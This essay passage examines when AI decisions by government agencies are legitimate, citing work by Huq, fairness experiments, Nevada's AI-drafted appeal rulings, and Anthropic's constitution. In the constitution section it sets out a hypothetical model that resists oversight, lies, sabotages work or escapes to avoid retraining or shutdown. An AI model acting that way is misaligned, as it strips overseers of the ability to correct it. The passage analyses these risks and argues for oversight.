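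*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of the duties that decision-makers owe the public. On this view, the agency's claimants need to know which facts the AI relied on and what would change its answer, so that they can contest a refusal, but they don't need to understand its billions of numerical settings. Officials' brains are opaque too, and an official may honestly give a reason that wasn't the one she acted on.

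But Danaher's worry was partly about participation, which an explanation doesn't provide. If the AI gradually came to treat long commutes as hardship, the public would have had no part in the change, even if every claimant received a clear explanation. The agency could address this by publishing the AI's working definition of hardship and letting an elected body approve any revision, without having to slow down the reading of payroll records.

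### The case against a general right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) points out that no jurisdiction has defined precisely what such a right involves. He considers whether accuracy, the chance to take part, the duty to give reasons or the wider effects on society could justify such a right against the state, and finds that none of them does so in general. People are often inaccurate and biased, and officials often make decisions without talking to the person affected. Huq instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, describes this as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

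Huq's case is very strong for claims that depend on income or diagnosis. A claimant who is wrongly refused because the agency wanted a human to decide loses money she needs, and it is little comfort that a human made the decision. But a right to a better decision assumes some standard for what counts as better, and Huq doesn't show that a machine should set the standard for hardship. He argues against a general right to a human decision, so he can accept that people should decide particular kinds of question.

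*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about European law. It argues that the right has failed at all of its purposes, from accuracy to the protection of dignity. It also argues that the law should protect human agency in other ways, and that putting humans in the loop won't be enough.

The claimant could be given some control by letting her choose between the AI and an official. If she chose the official knowing that officials make more mistakes, she would have accepted the risk herself, which would remove much of the objection to the extra errors. The public would still pay for any benefit the official wrongly awarded. People making false claims would also prefer the official if they expected the AI to catch them, so the agency would probably need to audit the officials' decisions.

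Shany (2023) finds that advocates of new human rights have usually offered moral claims, an analysis of the problem and evidence of broad political support. Several researchers have directly measured public support for human decisions.

### Do people find human decisions fairer?

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which Americans read descriptions of cases before human and AI judges and rated how fair the procedure was. On the whole, they saw AI judges as less fair, a difference the researchers call the human–AI fairness gap. But the AI procedure seemed fairer when it included a hearing or produced a decision that people could interpret. In some conditions, it seemed no less fair than a procedure before a human judge.

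Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that the gap had more to do with beliefs about accuracy and how thoroughly the judge considered the case than with doubts about whether the person had a chance to speak or whether the judge understood her point of view. So the participants seem to have preferred human judges largely because they expected them to judge better. If so, the preference should weaken as people learn that AI makes fewer mistakes, and it is poor evidence that the public believes in a right to a human decision regardless of accuracy.

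*Fair governance with humans and machines* reports a similar pattern for government decisions. Participants considered predictive policing, school admissions and refugee relocation, with different amounts of human involvement. They rated full automation as the least fair and a machine's prediction with a lot of human involvement as the fairest, above a person deciding alone. Perceived differences in accuracy explained part of the result.

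*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants were given descriptions of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The decisions were made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final authority. Leaving the final authority with a human eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial in some other groups.

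An agency could make its AI's decisions seem as fair as an official's own by having an official quickly sign them, but the signature would protect hardly anyone from a mistake. People can therefore consider a procedure fair when it lacks most of what would justify their confidence. They can also consider a sound procedure unfair, for instance because they underestimate the AI's accuracy.

Perceived fairness still matters. As Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia note, earlier research found that people obey the law partly because they see its procedures as just. A claimant who thinks the agency is unfair may be less honest with it, or never apply. An agency can use surveys to detect this problem and learn which changes would help. Surveys can also reveal what people care about, which is relevant to any theory that requires authority to have a justification citizens can accept. But Estlund's standard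 concerns what reasonable people could accept, presumably knowing the facts, and not how a description strikes someone who doesn't know that the official spent 15 seconds on the file. The experiments also asked people to rate imagined cases, and someone who has just lost her own benefit may care more about the mistake, or more about having nobody to talk to.

### Why Anthropic asks its model to accept oversight

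*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have and explains the reasons for them. It asks Claude to prioritize "broad safety", which means not undermining appropriate human oversight, even over its other ethical values during the current period of AI development.

They don't argue that people judge better. When they explain why Claude should be slow to act alone, for example on discovering a fraud, they say this is not because its reasoning is "inherently worse than a human's". It may lack context, be the target of a deception, or repeat one mistake across many conversations. Their main argument for oversight is that training is imperfect. A model could end up with harmful values without knowing it, and people can't yet verify whether its values are good enough to trust. They compare four cases:

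| | Model accepts oversight | Model resists oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Good values | Very little lost | Probably no catastrophe, but only through luck |
| Bad values | People can avert disasters | Possible catastrophe |

The calculation is much like the one for a veto. If a model has bad values with probability p, oversight that catches a share s of the resulting disasters is worth having when

p × s × H > (1 − p) × c

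where H is the harm of a disaster and c is what people lose by holding back a model with good values. Say H is 1,000 times c. If people catch every disaster, oversight is worthwhile once p exceeds about 0.1%. If they catch only one in ten, p has to exceed about 1%. So the overseers can be worse judges than the model on nearly every question and still be worth having, but they can't be blind to its failures.

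Unlike Estlund's argument, this one bases people's authority on what they don't yet know about AI, so the authority shrinks as they learn more. Askell and colleagues accept this. They expect to loosen the restrictions as research improves and to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows, and they admit that they may be imposing controls they would regret if they could verify its values. If people had good reason to trust a model completely, this argument would no longer justify overseeing it.

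They also give a reason that would still apply if the AI were trustworthy, though they develop it much less. They would rather keep power spread widely than centralise it around values that sound appealing today, partly because they give weight to "the fairness, inclusiveness, and legitimacy of the process".

The authority people keep over Claude is narrower than a general right to decide. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent, but it should not lie, sabotage its work or escape to prevent people from stopping or retraining it. Their authority is therefore closer to a veto than to a judge's power. The final say on safety belongs to Anthropic's official decision-making processes, not to people in general. If someone steals the model, or a group inside the company bypasses those processes, Claude no longer has to support oversight by those people.

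Critics have focused on that choice of overseer. An article in Lawfare objects that calling the document a constitution borrows the authority of public law for a corporate product. Nossel, in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, complains that the document gives users aspirations when they need enforceable rights. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* cites reports that the US military used Claude to help identify targets during its strikes on Iran in March 2026. It credits Anthropic with resisting the government more forcefully than any other major AI company, but argues that such questions belong to legislatures, treaties and democratic publics and shouldn't depend on one chief executive's courage.

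These criticisms don't refute the argument from imperfect training. Somebody has to be able to correct a faulty model, and its developer is well placed to do it. But being able to correct the model doesn't give the developer the right to decide what it should value, just as knowing best what the state should do wouldn't give someone the right to rule it.

### Asking the public how AI should behave

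Developers have tried to answer this objection by consulting the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. It later added one of them, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

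OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a larger exercise, in which the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the document. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, adopting some, deferring others, and setting the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It also released the data for other researchers to use.

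These exercises had real effects, and publishing a document like the Model Spec gives outsiders something to criticise. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec partly as a target that the company's models don't yet always meet, so the public can also use it to check the models' behaviour.

The participants only gave advice, and the company decided what to do with it. A well-chosen sample of 1,000 people can show fairly accurately what a population thinks, but it doesn't let that population choose. Nobody elected the participants, and the billions of people they were meant to reflect can't remove them or reverse the result. Agreement with an existing document also confers less authority than it seems to, because the company had already decided what the document would cover. A more demanding arrangement would let a public body propose its own principles, and would require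 the developer to adopt them or give its reasons to someone who could overrule it.

### If officials only sign

Nevada has planned something close to a signature-only system for appeals over unemployment benefits. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an AI reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, then drafts a ruling with its own analysis of whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee reviews the draft and, if they agree, signs and issues it. If they disagree, they revise it and the department investigates the discrepancy. The state hoped to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes.

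If the referee also ran the hearing, she has listened to the claimant, and five minutes may be enough for her to see that the draft misses the point. If she didn't, a five-minute review preserves little of what the arguments for human judgment were meant to protect. Although she could be in the claimant's position herself, she hasn't really judged the claim, and if asked for reasons she can only repeat the machine's. The investigation might improve the AI, but it also gives her a reason to agree with it.

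A signature doesn't always mean that the signer personally made the decision. British ministers have never read most of the decisions issued in their names, and since the *Carltona* case in 1943 the courts have accepted that civil servants can take them on a minister's behalf. The minister answers to Parliament for the department's work. The signature is honest because everyone knows, or could know, that a civil servant may have made the decision.

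Similarly, the disability agency's decisions might well be legitimate without an official's signature on each one if Parliament authorised the AI to decide questions of income and diagnosis, an elected body approved the definition of hardship, a named director answered for the system's errors and had the power to suspend it, and a claimant could still ask for a person to hear her objection. Adding the signature of an official who had no time to review the case would make a decision less legitimate, because it would mislead the claimant into thinking that someone had considered her case.
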